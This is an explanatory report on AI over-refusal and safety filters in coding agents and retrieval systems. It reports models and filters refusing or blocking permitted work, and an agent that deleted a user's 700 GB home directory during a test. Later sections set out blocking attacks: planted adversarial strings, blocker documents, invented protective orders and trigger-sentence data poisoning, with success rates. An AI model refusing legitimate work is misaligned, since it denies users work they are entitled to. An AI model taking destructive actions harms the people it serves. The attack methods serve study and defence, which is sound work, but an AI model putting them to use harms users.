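Harmful queries usually contain harmless words too. One example from Xue and colleagues asks how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office. Only the breaking in and the stealing are objectionable, but training pairs the refusal with the whole query, so the model can also learn to associate refusal with filing cabinets, offices and the phrase "explain the steps". Xue and colleagues call these harmless parts refusal triggers.

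To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from the training queries and keep everything else. The filing-cabinet query became a question about getting into the cabinet legally. They checked that GPT-4o itself would answer the cleaned-up queries, then had it rewrite them to be less and less like the originals. The table shows how often a version of Llama 3 with little tendency to refuse rejected these harmless queries before and after safety training.

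| Harmless query | Before safety training | Trained only on refusals ($\alpha = 1$) | Trained on both kinds ($\alpha = 0.2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent removed, the rest kept | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Same content in other words | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| One detail dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Several details dropped | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

In the last column, the model refuses queries less often as they become less similar to the harmful original. Llama 2's internal activations fit this pattern. In a test, the ordinary queries it refused were closer to the triggers, on average, than the ones it answered.

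The proposed fix is to train the model to answer the triggers. For Llama 3, 248 such examples worked much better than about 22,000 general ones. Refusals of school maths problems fell from 96% to 1%, and refusals of database queries from 99% to 5%. The model still refused 59% of a set of harmless questions that look harmful, down from nearly 100%. But harmful queries from one benchmark succeeded 8% of the time, compared with 1.4% for the model trained on general examples and 86% before any safety training. Xue and colleagues identified refusals by keywords such as "sorry", a crude method whose errors are unlikely to explain differences this large.

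Filters learn from labelled examples too. If nearly all the pathogen names in a filter's training data appear in examples labelled harmful, the filter could learn to flag the names instead of the harm. This study didn't test that, but it would fit the drop in fallbacks after Anthropic retrained its biology classifier.

The problem persisted in much larger models, at least until 2025. In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) wrote questions that look harmful but are acceptable to answer, and put about 1,100 of them to 29 models. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with fewer than half, while DeepSeek-R1 complied with 88%. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had refused while the questions were being written, so the refusal rates are much higher than users would normally see. Here too, the models had been trained to refuse, and the questions were typed messages.

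### Harmful passages beside a harmless question

*Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, October 2025) presents RAGRefuse, a benchmark that is the closest experiment to the four test cases. In retrieval-augmented generation, an application searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the context. RAGRefuse varies the question and the passages separately, so it covers all four cells of the request-and-material table. It tests trained refusal without a filter.

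The benchmark has 2,970 items in six domains: medical, chemical, cybersecurity, legal, financial and other. Each item pairs a harmless or harmful question with three, five or seven passages. The passages follow one of 15 patterns, which are entirely harmless, entirely harmful or a mix of the two in a fixed order. In one item, the question is how a clinician should evaluate chest pain. Two of the passages describe triage and heart tests, and the third concerns a fake medical certificate for euthanasia.

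The researchers tested two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen1.5-7B, on 495 items. Another language model classified each reply as an answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal. The researchers counted any refusal of a harmless question as over-refusal, whatever the passages contained.

Llama refused 53.4% of the harmless questions and Qwen 4.7%. For Llama, the passages mattered a great deal:

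- **Arrangement.** Sets of harmless passages had little effect on refusals. Placing one harmful passage between two harmless ones roughly doubled the rate.
- **Density.** Refusals rose steeply with the number of harmful passages. Going from three passages to seven in the same pattern added roughly 20–25% more refusals, although this also made the context longer.
- **Domain.** Llama refused most often in chemistry, then in medicine and law, and least often in cybersecurity and the "other" category. Qwen's few refusals were mainly in finance.

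The gap between the models shows that a harmful passage doesn't have to cause a refusal. But Qwen may also have been more willing to answer harmful questions, so we can't tell from the gap which model is safer.

Maskey and colleagues then reduced the refusals by steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it writes. They averaged the activations from harmless questions that the model had answered, with only harmless passages in the context. They did the same for harmless questions that it had refused because of harmful passages. Subtracting the second average from the first gives a direction $\mathbf{v}$ that points from refusing towards answering. For each new token, they add a multiple of $\mathbf{v}$ to the activations $\mathbf{h}$ at one of the model's middle layers:

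$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{v}$$

$\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering. Steering lowered over-refusal, the share of harmless questions a model refuses, from 53.4% to 4.3% for Llama (a drop of about 92%) and from 4.7% to zero for Qwen. Most of the improvement came on mixed sets of passages and in the domains where each model had refused most.

These figures warrant considerable caution. Maskey and colleagues claim that steering preserves legitimate refusals, but they don't report how often the steered models refused harmful questions. Steering a model towards answering could make it refuse those less often too. They also chose the steering layer and strength using part of the test set, which tends to make a method look better than it is.

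Some of the replies counted as refusals may not have been refusals, because the prompt restricted the models to the information in the passages. If every passage is about forging certificates, a model can truthfully reply that the passages don't explain how to evaluate chest pain, and the judge might count that as an indirect refusal.

The percentages also look inconsistent with the question counts. The paper lists 263 harmless and 232 harmful test questions, but all three non-zero rates are possible with 232 questions and none with 263. The researchers may have swapped the two counts or left some questions out. Either way, the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

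### A filter that blocked an encyclopedia

There is much less public evidence on how filters react to ingested material. One clear example comes from *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), in which models played a guessing game. They had to identify one of up to 1,024 Wikipedia paragraphs by asking yes-or-no questions. Two of the six providers, both hosted in China, refused some prompts. Z.ai rejected every prompt with 1,024 paragraphs, about 126,000 tokens long, as potentially unsafe or sensitive. Moonshot rejected prompts with 512 and 1,024 paragraphs as high risk. The error messages didn't identify the passage responsible.

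The experimenters found the triggers by removing paragraphs and trying again, which took 105 calls for Moonshot. The three paragraphs that caused Moonshot's blocks described a class of Taiwanese frigates, a Chinese intellectual purged in the Anti-Rightist Campaign, and Simon Cheng, a Hong Kong activist whom the Chinese authorities detained in 2019. The Cheng paragraph also triggered Z.ai's filter. It passed once the experimenters deleted a sentence that mentioned both his detention and an accusation of soliciting prostitutes, so either part could have been the trigger.

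The example shows how flagging one paragraph can lead to refusal of the whole request, even though the request was to play a game. It can't show how often a biology filter would block a harmless request, because these filters flagged politically sensitive text, and an encyclopedia entry about a frigate isn't dangerous in the way a toxin protocol is.

It also shows why long contexts are vulnerable. If each paragraph has a small chance $q$ of triggering the filter, the chance that at least one of $N$ paragraphs does so is

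$$1-(1-q)^N.$$

If $q$ is the observed 3 in 1,024 and triggers are scattered at random, the chance of at least one trigger is about 17% in 64 paragraphs and 78% in 512, even though the user's request is the same.

### When a plain request is harmful help

A serious argument against judging only the request is that translating, extracting or completing dangerous material can be harmful even when the request is ordinary. The words "Translate this document" are harmless, but if the document is a bomb manual, an AI that complies produces bomb-making instructions.

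Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* that models should stop when a user gives them harmful content as part of a harmless task. They point out that one professional code requires human translators to refuse material that could harm the public interest, such as texts on weapon production. They say safety training teaches models to refuse harmful tasks but neglects harmful content in harmless ones.

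Researchers paired 1,357 harmful passages with nine plain tasks and ran every combination on nine models. Averaged over the models, translation produced a harmful reply 51% of the time, summarising 40%, explaining 35%, polishing 32% and extending the text 27%. Newer models weren't reliably stricter. Across all nine tasks, GPT-5.2 gave harmful replies 36% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 39%, compared with 22% for the older GPT-4 Turbo and 4% for Llama 3. Some models could recognise the problem when told to look for it. In a smaller test on hateful passages, GPT-3.5 Turbo translated all of them by default, but only 28% when the prompt told it to check safety first.

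The researchers counted a reply as harmful if OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged it. A faithful translation of a threat will usually contain a threat, even if the user is a victim preparing a police report. So the 51% measures how often models carried harmful text into their replies, not how often they helped someone do harm. The passages covered hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content and violence, so the results don't directly cover biology or hacking. These results concern the answering models, but Chu and colleagues also tested filters separately and found that most missed more harmful text when harmless text surrounded it.

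OpenAI's Model Spec takes nearly the opposite position, because its permission to transform what the user supplies covers hazardous information and, according to Mowshowitz's summary, sensitive personal data too. The natural defence of this rule is that the user already has the content. That defence is strong for some tasks and weak for others, because the user doesn't always end up with only what they started with:

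- **Correcting or reformatting** a text leaves the user with roughly the same information.
- **Extracting** can turn steps scattered over 300 pages into a usable list.
- **Translating** gives the text to people who couldn't read it before.
- **Completing** supplies information that wasn't in the material at all.

Completing harmful material is the clearest case of harmful help. "Fill in the missing temperature in step 4" is an ordinary request, but if the file is an incomplete protocol for a nerve agent, the answer may be the only thing the user lacked. In tests by Chu and colleagues, GPT-5.2's harmful extensions followed the source text less closely than any other model's, which suggests that it added more from its own knowledge.

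So a plainly worded request isn't always an acceptable one. A filter has to consider what the request means for this particular file, and what the reply would add to what the user already has. The renaming adds only a new function name. What the summary adds depends on what the model writes. The model might write that one chapter contains instructions for making a nerve agent and describe the rest of the report, which gives a misuser very little. Or it might list the ingredients, quantities and steps in order. The request and the file are the same in both cases, so the filter can tell them apart only by reading the reply.

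## How flags arise and persist in agent sessions

Each of the four test cases has one request and one reply. In an agent session, a single request can lead to dozens of calls to the model, and a filter may check every one. More checks mean more chances for a false flag, and the text that caused one flag usually stays in the context, so it can cause another on a later call.

### Why "continue" gets blocked

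Suppose the programmer in the renaming case has been working with the agent for an hour when it opens the file with the pathogen table.

1. The filter flags the table, and the provider blocks the call.
2. The programmer takes this for a glitch and types "continue".
3. The application sends the same history again, table included, with that one word at the end.
4. The filter reads the table again and raises the same flag.

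If the programmer gave up on the renaming and typed "never mind, fix the tests instead," the session would still be stuck, because the table would still be in the history.

This happens only if the filter reads earlier turns, the application keeps the flagged text, and nothing later lowers the score. Any of these conditions can fail. OpenAI's second-stage check judges the response, so a harmless reply to "continue" could get through. Some coding tools summarise long conversations to save space, and the summary may leave out the table. Chu and colleagues found that most filters missed more harmful text when harmless text surrounded it, so a long session might also make the filter less likely to flag the table.

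The user can start a new session, but the agent then loses its working history and has to read the project again. If the task still requires the file with the table, the new session will probably be flagged too. For its Fable models, Anthropic says editing the previous message before retrying often helps. That should work best when the trigger is in the message, since editing the message doesn't remove a trigger from a file.

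### The arithmetic of many checks

Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of the calls it checks, and a session has 200 calls. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{200} \approx 0.18.$$

So a filter that is wrong once in 1,000 checks would interrupt about 18% of long sessions.

But real checks aren't independent. Call 101 contains almost the same text as call 100, so the filter will usually give both the same result. The next table compares three ways false flags could be distributed. In all three, the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of calls on average, which is one flag for every five sessions.

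| Pattern of false flags | Sessions with at least one | Flags in an affected session |
|---|---|---|
| Every call has a 0.1% chance | 18% | About 1 |
| One session in 100 is prone to flags, and each of its calls has a 10% chance | 1% | About 20 |
| One session in 1,000 starts with text that always triggers the filter | 0.1% | 200 |

For a given error rate per call, dependence leads to fewer affected sessions, but those sessions are much worse. The user can retry and carry on in the first row, while no retry works in the last row.

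The calculation changes if 0.1% is the error rate for each new piece of text, such as a file or a command's output, and every flag persists. With one new piece per call, 18% of sessions are still blocked by the end, but now each stays blocked from its first flag onwards. If users keep trying, the share of all calls that the filter blocks is

$$\frac{1}{200}\sum_{k=1}^{200}\left(1-0.999^{k}\right) \approx 0.094.$$

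That is over 9% of calls, from a filter that would score 0.1% in a test on separate passages. To learn how a filter will behave in agent sessions, a provider has to test it on whole sessions.

There is some evidence that flags persist. Anthropic warns developers that resending a refused request to the same model usually leads to another refusal. If false flags were independent at 0.1% per call, a retry after a false flag would succeed 99.9% of the time. However, the warning also covers correct refusals, which should repeat. Anthropic also tells developers to allow retries per request rather than per turn, because one turn can produce several refusals when an agent has subagents (other model instances working on parts of the task). If five subagents open the same file, the same table can set off the filter in all five.

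*Claude opus 4.7* (2026), a bug report on the forum of the code editor Cursor, describes blocks on requests as simple as changing a flag from true to false. The user wrote that the error became more frequent even when the prompt did not change. If that is accurate, something other than the prompt must have changed. The growing session history may be the cause, but a change to the filter during the day could have produced the same pattern.

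### When "hello" was enough

Users see their own message and a notice, but not the filter's score or the passage that raised it. So their reports can be good evidence that a false flag occurred but poor evidence of why.

Mike Famulare, a principal research scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, filed the best-known report when Fable 5 launched in June 2026. He wrote that Claude Code had switched him to Opus 4.8 on the first turn of "essentially every session on my account" (quoted in Claburn, 2026, *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, The Register). In one of those sessions he had typed only "hello!", and the agent had read no files and called no tools.

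*Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026), a post by Hyrax, which sells automated code review, reports that Famulare saw the flag in six sessions in a row and concluded that the filter was scoring the preamble Claude Code sends with every request. The preamble contains the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the names of the user's MCP servers, which connect the assistant to outside tools and data. One of his servers was named `IHME_Global_Burden_of_Disease_Historic_Projections`.

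If Famulare described his sessions correctly, the "hello!" he typed almost certainly didn't cause the flags. It is plausible, but much less certain, that the server names did. The flags followed his user account, so something else tied to it could also have caused them. Disconnecting the servers and typing "hello!" again would help test this, but Hyrax doesn't mention such a test. An Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged to The Register that the safeguards were too strict, but that doesn't confirm what caused these flags.

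Hyrax also describes the switch to Opus 4.8 as silent, as Famulare did, which is wrong or at least contradicts Anthropic. Claburn writes that the user gets a notice. Willison, a developer who writes a widely read weblog, reproduces a statement in which Anthropic says the switches for cybersecurity and biology were already visible and promises to make its safeguard against developing rival AI models visible too. Famulare may still have missed the notice or not received one.

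If the trigger is in the preamble, starting a new session wouldn't help, because the trigger comes back each time, as in the last row of the table. The user would have to work out which tool is responsible and then rename or disconnect it.

Claburn lists other complaints from the same days, including one about a refusal to help edit the résumé of an application security architect. An immunologist reported that the word "cancer" set off the filter. The user seems to have supplied the sensitive subject in both cases, so they are better evidence about the filter's threshold than about its scope.

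### A blocklist and a one-line fix

Ordinary commands can bring a lot of alarming text into a session. yurukusa's *Claude Code blocked your legitimate work as a "cyber" policy violation?* (2026), a heavy user's collection of such reports, describes an agent that printed a 17,000-line blocklist into the conversation during routine system administration. By yurukusa's account, that output alone triggered the cyber safeguards. A blocklist is a defensive tool, but it lists things that somebody wants to keep out. In two other reports on the page, the filter blocked even "ok" after an initial false flag.

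These reports fit the mechanism well. yurukusa's own theory is that the filter becomes more sensitive as a session accumulates security vocabulary. But yurukusa's *Claude Code keeps blocking you with a "Usage Policy violation"*, which covers a wave of blocks in June, says that users' vocabulary isn't the cause. In that wave, the filter reacted to "hi" and to a routine version-control command, in turns with no security content. Each explanation could be right about a different version of the product. Both are better treated as guesses, because they come from the same person in the same period and neither is based on anything the filter reported.

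yurukusa counted more than 25 reports of false usage-policy blocks filed between May 18 and May 27, 2026, with no comment from Anthropic. The reports show that more than one user had the problem, but we can't calculate a rate from them without knowing how many sessions ran without trouble.

In a case from November 2026, by contrast, the model itself brought the sensitive material into the conversation. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a senior product engineer recounts asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a project he works on. It found an oversight that one line of code would fix, but when he told it to go ahead, the safeguards stopped the work. He finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, which confirmed the flaw, helped fix it and checked the result.

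KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026) points out that this is one person's experience and that he doesn't name the Claude model involved. He published no logs. Anthropic's usage policy explicitly permits security research on systems the user owns or operates, according to KIberblick, and a block doesn't by itself mean the user broke the rules. Anthropic also says customers can use its general models to patch known issues without going through its verification programme. If the account is right, the block contradicts that assurance.

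The flag may have come from the model's own description of a working vulnerability, which was already in the context when the engineer asked for the fix. A filter might treat that description as the first half of an attack. But the engineer had also asked about security in his own words, so his request, or the fix as the model began to write it, might have triggered the filter instead. The case is therefore weak evidence about which text caused the flag, though it is good evidence that over-refusal can leave software less safe.

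### Reports about OpenAI's Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, drew similar complaints. Vaughan, in *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, counts at least ten substantive reports of false cyber flags between April and July 2026. The flagged work included tasks such as system administration, defensive security and maintenance of a local code repository. Vaughan believes that the filter scores the whole conversation, so harmless commands can be flagged because of words used earlier. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this, and he presents it partly as an inference from the complaints.

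One Codex failure has a confirmed cause, but it involved a different mechanism. Guardian, a component of Codex, is an action gate that reviews what the agent does. A version released on July 9 gave it a new prompt, and according to Vaughan, Guardian then treated ordinary uploads of code to private repositories as data theft. OpenAI released a corrected version on July 13 and wrote in the release note that it had restored the earlier review policy after "rolling back a prompting regression".

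The note confirms that a new prompt made Guardian worse, but it doesn't cover whether Codex's separate cyber filter reacts to old text in the conversation. The episode also shows that judging actions doesn't eliminate false positives, because Guardian correctly evaluated an action, a proposed upload, but wrongly flagged it.

### Refusals caused by the product's own instructions

Some refusals that follow a file read come from instructions given to the model rather than from a filter. In April 2026, users of Claude Code reported that Opus 4.7 would read their source files and then decline to edit them. rentierdigital's *Opus 4.7 Refuses to Edit Code It Just Read*, a blog post that collects these reports, attributes the refusals to a reminder that Claude Code added to the result of every file read. The reminder warned that the file might contain malware and told the model to look for signs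 of it and alert the user if it found any. It ended, "You MUST refuse to improve or augment the code."

The last sentence isn't explicitly limited to malware, though most readers would take it that way, so a model that follows it literally will refuse to edit any file it reads. In one report, a user ran five subagents on the same job; three refused and two finished. Another user intercepted Claude Code's traffic and recorded 10,040 copies of the reminder over 32 days, none of them attached to malware.

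The explanation fits how Anthropic advertised Opus 4.7, as a model that "pays precise attention to instructions", but the blog's author concedes that Anthropic hasn't confirmed it. The same post mentions an earlier report of the bug that was closed as fixed in February, two months before Opus 4.7 came out, so a more literal model may have made the refusals more common but can't be the whole cause.

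These are trained refusals, not flags, so rewriting one sentence of the reminder might affect them, but retuning a classifier wouldn't. They accumulate much as flags do, because each file the agent opens adds another copy of the instruction.

Anthropic has confirmed a cause of this type in another case. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* (2026) quotes Anthropic employee Addy Osmani, who said on October 30 that the company had added two sentences to Claude Code's prompt for Opus 5.5. The sentences steer the model away from recreating someone else's game.

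The same article reports that Claude Code was blocking reverse engineering, working out how a program functions from its finished form. One developer could no longer check his own software with Opus 5.5, but could after switching to Opus 4.8. He suspected that another new rule in the prompt was the cause. The switch doesn't show whether he was right, because a filter with stricter settings for Opus 5.5 would produce the same result.

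### What Anthropic's rates measure

User reports can't show how common false flags are, and only the provider has the data for that. The figure of under 5% of sessions for Fable 5 comes from Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

That figure includes sessions in which the filter was right, so it isn't a false-positive rate. It also can't be converted into an error rate per call. A 5% session rate would correspond to flags on about 0.026% of calls if every session had 200 independent checks, and on 5% of calls if every session had only one. Anthropic didn't publish session lengths alongside the figure. The Register asked the company to quantify the refusals and got no immediate answer.

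Flag rates also differ between users, which the average doesn't show. Famulare reported flags in nearly all his sessions, which is compatible with an average below 5% if most people never see one. Independent testers found higher rates on harder tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, another version of the article, says the model refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult academic test. These rates are per task, so they aren't directly comparable to a rate per session, but they do show how much the rate depends on the workload.

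Anthropic can also retune a filter without changing the model, a caveat that seconds0's *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* gives about its own test on harmless exam questions. Any published rate therefore describes the filter only as it was when tested.

The biology update of August 2026 is the clearest example. Anthropic expected users to notice the 85% drop in biology fallbacks on everyday health questions, educational questions and clinical tasks. Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in the preceding weeks users had reported that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task.

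The 85% is a relative reduction, so its practical effect depends on the starting rate, which Anthropic didn't give. If biology fallbacks had affected 2% of sessions, an 85% cut would bring that down to 0.3%. The reduction applies only to biology, so it doesn't help a user whose context contains a blocklist or a security flaw. It also covers all biology fallbacks, including correct ones.

The reduction also won't be the same for everyone who works with biology. After the update, Fable 5 still fell back on requests in dual-use fields such as virology, and Anthropic said it wasn't yet usable for professional biology research. The diagnostics company's pathogen table is much closer to virology than to a question about lab results, so the renaming could easily be among the remaining 15%.

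### Sticky routing and the bill

After a conversation falls back to another model, Anthropic's API sends later requests in that conversation directly to the fallback model for about an hour, provided the requests have fallback turned on. Anthropic calls this sticky routing and says it does this because the original model would predictably decline again on every turn.

The API recognises the conversation by storing a hash, a short code computed from the conversation's opening portion, but not the text itself. If a developer rebuilds the conversation without the pathogen table, the hash should therefore be different and the API should try the original model again. Anthropic calls the routing best-effort, so the API may return to the original model at any time, and the developer's code has to handle a new refusal.

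In the renaming case, sticky routing lets the programmer keep working instead of getting stuck, but the weaker fallback model also handles later turns, even those unrelated to the file. These turns don't carry the usual marker of a switch, because no model declined on that turn, so developers have to check the record of attempts or the name of the model that answered.

Whether a refusal costs money depends on its timing and category.

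| When the refusal comes | Category | What Anthropic bills for the refused attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Before any output | `bio`, `frontier_llm`, `reasoning_extraction` | The request, at normal rates |
| Before any output | `cyber`, `general_harms` or none | Nothing |
| Partway through the answer | Any | The input and the output so far |

The fallback model's answer costs extra, but on most models Anthropic gives a credit for the cost of loading the conversation into the fallback model's cache.

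At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a biology refusal on a context of 100,000 tokens costs $1, before any discount for cached text. If the table arrives with the third of ten calls and every later call tries Fable 5 first, the eight refusals alone cost $8, compared with $1 under sticky routing.

Anthropic bills these refusals to make it expensive to probe its safeguards at scale, and says it chose categories where it measures few false positives. That is sensible, but a low overall number doesn't help a customer whose work produces most of them. An honest user who types "continue" five times in a stuck session is billed for five refusals, just like an attacker who tries five variants. yurukusa argued in June that users pay twice for a false flag, once for the blocked request and again to rebuild the context in a new session. Under the November rules, a cyber refusal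 before any output is free, but rebuilding the context still costs money.

### A switch in the middle of a task

Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes how Sebastien Guillemot lost about 700 GB of files in August 2026 after a fallback to other models. He was tired of AI agents leaving junk in his computer's temporary folder, so he asked Fable to write a script that would give each agent its own subfolder and delete it afterwards. Fable started a new copy of itself to look for problems in the script. At this point the safeguards moved the work to Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8.

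Opus 4.8 tested whether the script would refuse to delete important folders, including Guillemot's home directory. The script passed. But the test's cleanup step used the same variable name as the test, and the variable still pointed to the home directory, so the cleanup deleted the directory. Guillemot recovered most of his data from version control, session logs and other sources.

Tom's Hardware suggests that the switch probably contributed, because Fable 5 is better at coding and might have noticed the reused name. That is a reasonable guess, but one accident isn't enough to confirm it, and Fable might have made the same mistake. The more direct causes were a test that ran against real folders and the lack of a daily backup.

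Besides handing the task to a weaker model, a switch could do harm by losing information. When Fable 5 hands a task to an Opus model through the API, the Opus model can't read Fable's earlier reasoning, and the API drops it. If the switch comes partway through a streamed answer, the Opus model receives only the text Fable had written so far. Any plan or warning that appeared only in the reasoning is lost. A flag in the middle of a risky operation can therefore pass the work to a less capable model that has less information about Fable's plan. It is unknown whether this played any part in Guillemot's case.

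## Text planted to make a filter or model refuse

If a pathogen table can stop an agent's work by accident, someone can also put one there on purpose. In the planted-text case, a stranger slips an alarming passage into a folder of invoices, and the user who wanted them in date order gets a refusal instead. This is a blocking attack, and it needs three conditions:

1. The attacker can write into something the system reads, such as a web page, a shared folder or a software package.
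2. The planted text alone can cause a refusal, even though the user's request is harmless.
3. The refusal serves the attacker.

An attacker may want a model to refuse so that information stays hidden. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) gives the examples of a business owner who wants to keep bad reviews out of AI-written summaries and an employee who wants to hide customer complaints. A malware author may want a security scanner to stop before it reaches the malicious code. Refusals are also inconspicuous because, unlike wrong answers, they contain nothing to fact-check, and models refuse often enough that one more looks normal.

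A blocking attack exploits a false positive, and the attacker controls only a small part of someone else's context. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the attacker is usually the user, who writes most of the input and exploits a false negative to get harmful output.

Blocking also differs from using a prompt injection to take over an agent, which works only if the model follows the planted text. A blocking attack can work because the model or filter flags the text as dangerous, so a model that never follows planted instructions may still be vulnerable. The two attacks overlap when the planted text simply tells the model to refuse.

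### Short strings that set off a filter

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, attacked filters directly. Their attacker plants text in a prompt template, the standard wording that a user's software adds to every request. The attacker might get in through a software flaw or trick the user into installing a malicious template. Let $f$ be the filter, which returns 1 for unsafe text and 0 for safe text, and let $u$ be the user's words and $t$ the template. The attacker looks for an altered template $t'$ such that, ideally for every safe $u$,

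$$f(u \oplus t) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad f(u \oplus t') = 1,$$

where $\oplus$ joins two texts. The filter and the user's words stay the same, and only the template changes.

The main target was Llama Guard, a family of filters whose parameters Meta has published, so an attacker can run an automated search on a private copy. The search produced strings that look more like nonsense than threats. Strings of about 30 characters, made only of English words, caused Llama Guard 3 to block 97.4% of harmless requests, which ranged from general questions to programming and maths. When the researchers also banned a list of toxic words, the strings grew to about 49 characters but worked just as well (97.6%), so a simple blocklist wouldn't have stopped them. Newer versions of the filter were no more resistant than older ones. With strings limited to English words, the first Llama Guard blocked 93.1%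 of harmless requests, and the attack needed longer strings.

The attack was weaker when the attacker could see only the system's replies, and weaker again against trained refusal in OpenAI's models:

| Target | What the attacker can see | Text at the end | Text at the start | Text at a random place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (filter) | Parameters | 98.8% | 94.4% | 83.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 (filter) | Replies only | 85.1% | 86.6% | 51.3% |
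| GPT-3.5 (trained refusal) | Replies only | 52.7% | 28.7% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o (trained refusal) | Replies only | 15.5% | 12.7% | 12.0% |

Strings that worked on Llama Guard 3 blocked 65.8% of requests on its predecessor but only 0.7% on GPT-4o. A company that runs an open filter unchanged is thus more exposed than one whose filter is secret, although secrecy alone would not have protected Llama Guard 3 very well. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o resisted the strings because reasoning models are less sensitive to meaningless text, but this explanation is doubtful because GPT-4o isn't usually classed as a reasoning model.

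These results probably overstate the danger from a planted file. A template puts the string in a fixed place next to a short request, and the attack worked best on short requests. A passage in a file is usually somewhere in the middle of a long context. The longest prompts in the experiment had about 3,000 characters, so it's hard to predict how well a 30-character string would work among 100,000 tokens.

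Existing jailbreak defences helped, but two of them left the filter catching fewer than 30% of unsafe prompts and raised its false alarm rate above 10%. The researchers also poisoned GPT-3.5's training data with 20 planted examples, which made it refuse 77.8% of requests that contained an innocent-looking trigger sentence. This attack requires access to the training data, which someone who can only edit a web page doesn't have.

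Anthropic's developer documentation on streaming refusals has included a fixed test string that makes Claude refuse, so that developers can check how their software handles refusals. If the string also works inside a file or a tool result, anyone who can write there can force a refusal without having to search for a string that works. It's also the easiest trigger to defend against, because an application can search incoming text for that exact string and remove it.

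### Documents that stop a system from answering

Retrieval systems are a natural target because many draw on pages that anyone can edit. In the experiments by Shafran and colleagues, the attacker adds one "blocker" document to the collection. One part of the document gets it retrieved, and another causes the refusal. The attacker knows the exact wording of the question and can query the system repeatedly while improving the document.

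When one of five retrieved documents was a blocker, meaning a document planted to stop the model from answering, six small open models failed to answer between 28% and 73% of the questions they had answered before, depending on the model and setting. The attack targeted the answering model rather than a filter, and it counted as a success if the model said "I don't know" or gave a safety refusal.

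The blockers rarely worked on models other than the one the attacker had tuned them for. On eight larger or commercial models, they blocked at most 13% of questions. They also read like gibberish, with an average perplexity (a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model) of 291, compared with 16 for ordinary documents. A simple check could therefore pick them out.

In this study, Llama-2-7B was the easiest model to block, and of the models compared, it scored highest for trustworthiness on a well-known benchmark. It makes sense that a model more inclined to refuse would be easier to block. But that ranking covered only three models, and other safety benchmarks showed no clear relation, so the finding is weak evidence of a general link.

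Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, largely overcame both weaknesses. Their attacker tests documents on a private imitation of the target system and never touches the system itself. The finished document reads like an encyclopedia entry or a legal record, contains no instructions, and presents the subject of the question as too risky to discuss. In one example, the user asks a harmless question about someone's identity, and the planted document is an invented protective order that makes answering look like a legal violation.

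The researchers planted one such document per question and tested nine models on three sets of 200 questions. GPT-5.2 failed to answer 68.5%, 76.3% and 94.5% of the questions in the three sets that it could otherwise answer. When the attacker prepared the documents using Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, they still blocked GPT-5.2 from answering 83.3% of the questions in one set. Li and colleagues attribute this to "alignment homogeneity", meaning that developers train their models to refuse similar things, so a text that stops one model tends to stop others.

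They also ran older attacks for comparison. The results on one question set show how differently crude and subtle texts have aged:

| Planted document | Llama-3-8B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An open demand for help with a weapon | 74.8% | 11.4% | 5.6% |
| An optimised gibberish string | 63.7% | 27.6% | 21.5% |
| An invented risk tied to the question | 61.6% | 64.4% | 76.3% |

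A likely reason is that strong models have become better at recognising that a demand in a document didn't come from the user. That skill doesn't help against the invented protective order, which contains no demand and seems relevant to the user's question.

The measure of success is broad here too, because it includes any reply that fails to answer. GPT-5.2 wrote the planted documents, judged the replies and was one of the targets, although people also checked its judgements. It is reasonable for a model to withhold a name when it finds a court order against giving it. The mistake is to treat the planted order as genuine, so the problem is partly false information and only partly over-refusal.

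Six defences gave uneven protection. Rewording the question before retrieval lowered the attack's success rate on GPT-5.2 from 68.5% to 43.8% in one set but barely changed it in the other two. A prompt-injection detector made little difference in two of the sets, as expected when the text contains no instructions. Having the system check whether its refusal was justified lowered the rate by at most 2.5 percentage points. The planted document supplies a plausible reason to refuse, which can mislead the system just as easily during this check.

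The attack also takes few model calls, about nine to prepare one document, compared with roughly 3,900 for the gibberish method. But each document blocks a particular question, so the attacker has to guess what users will ask.

### Malware that begins with a weapons request

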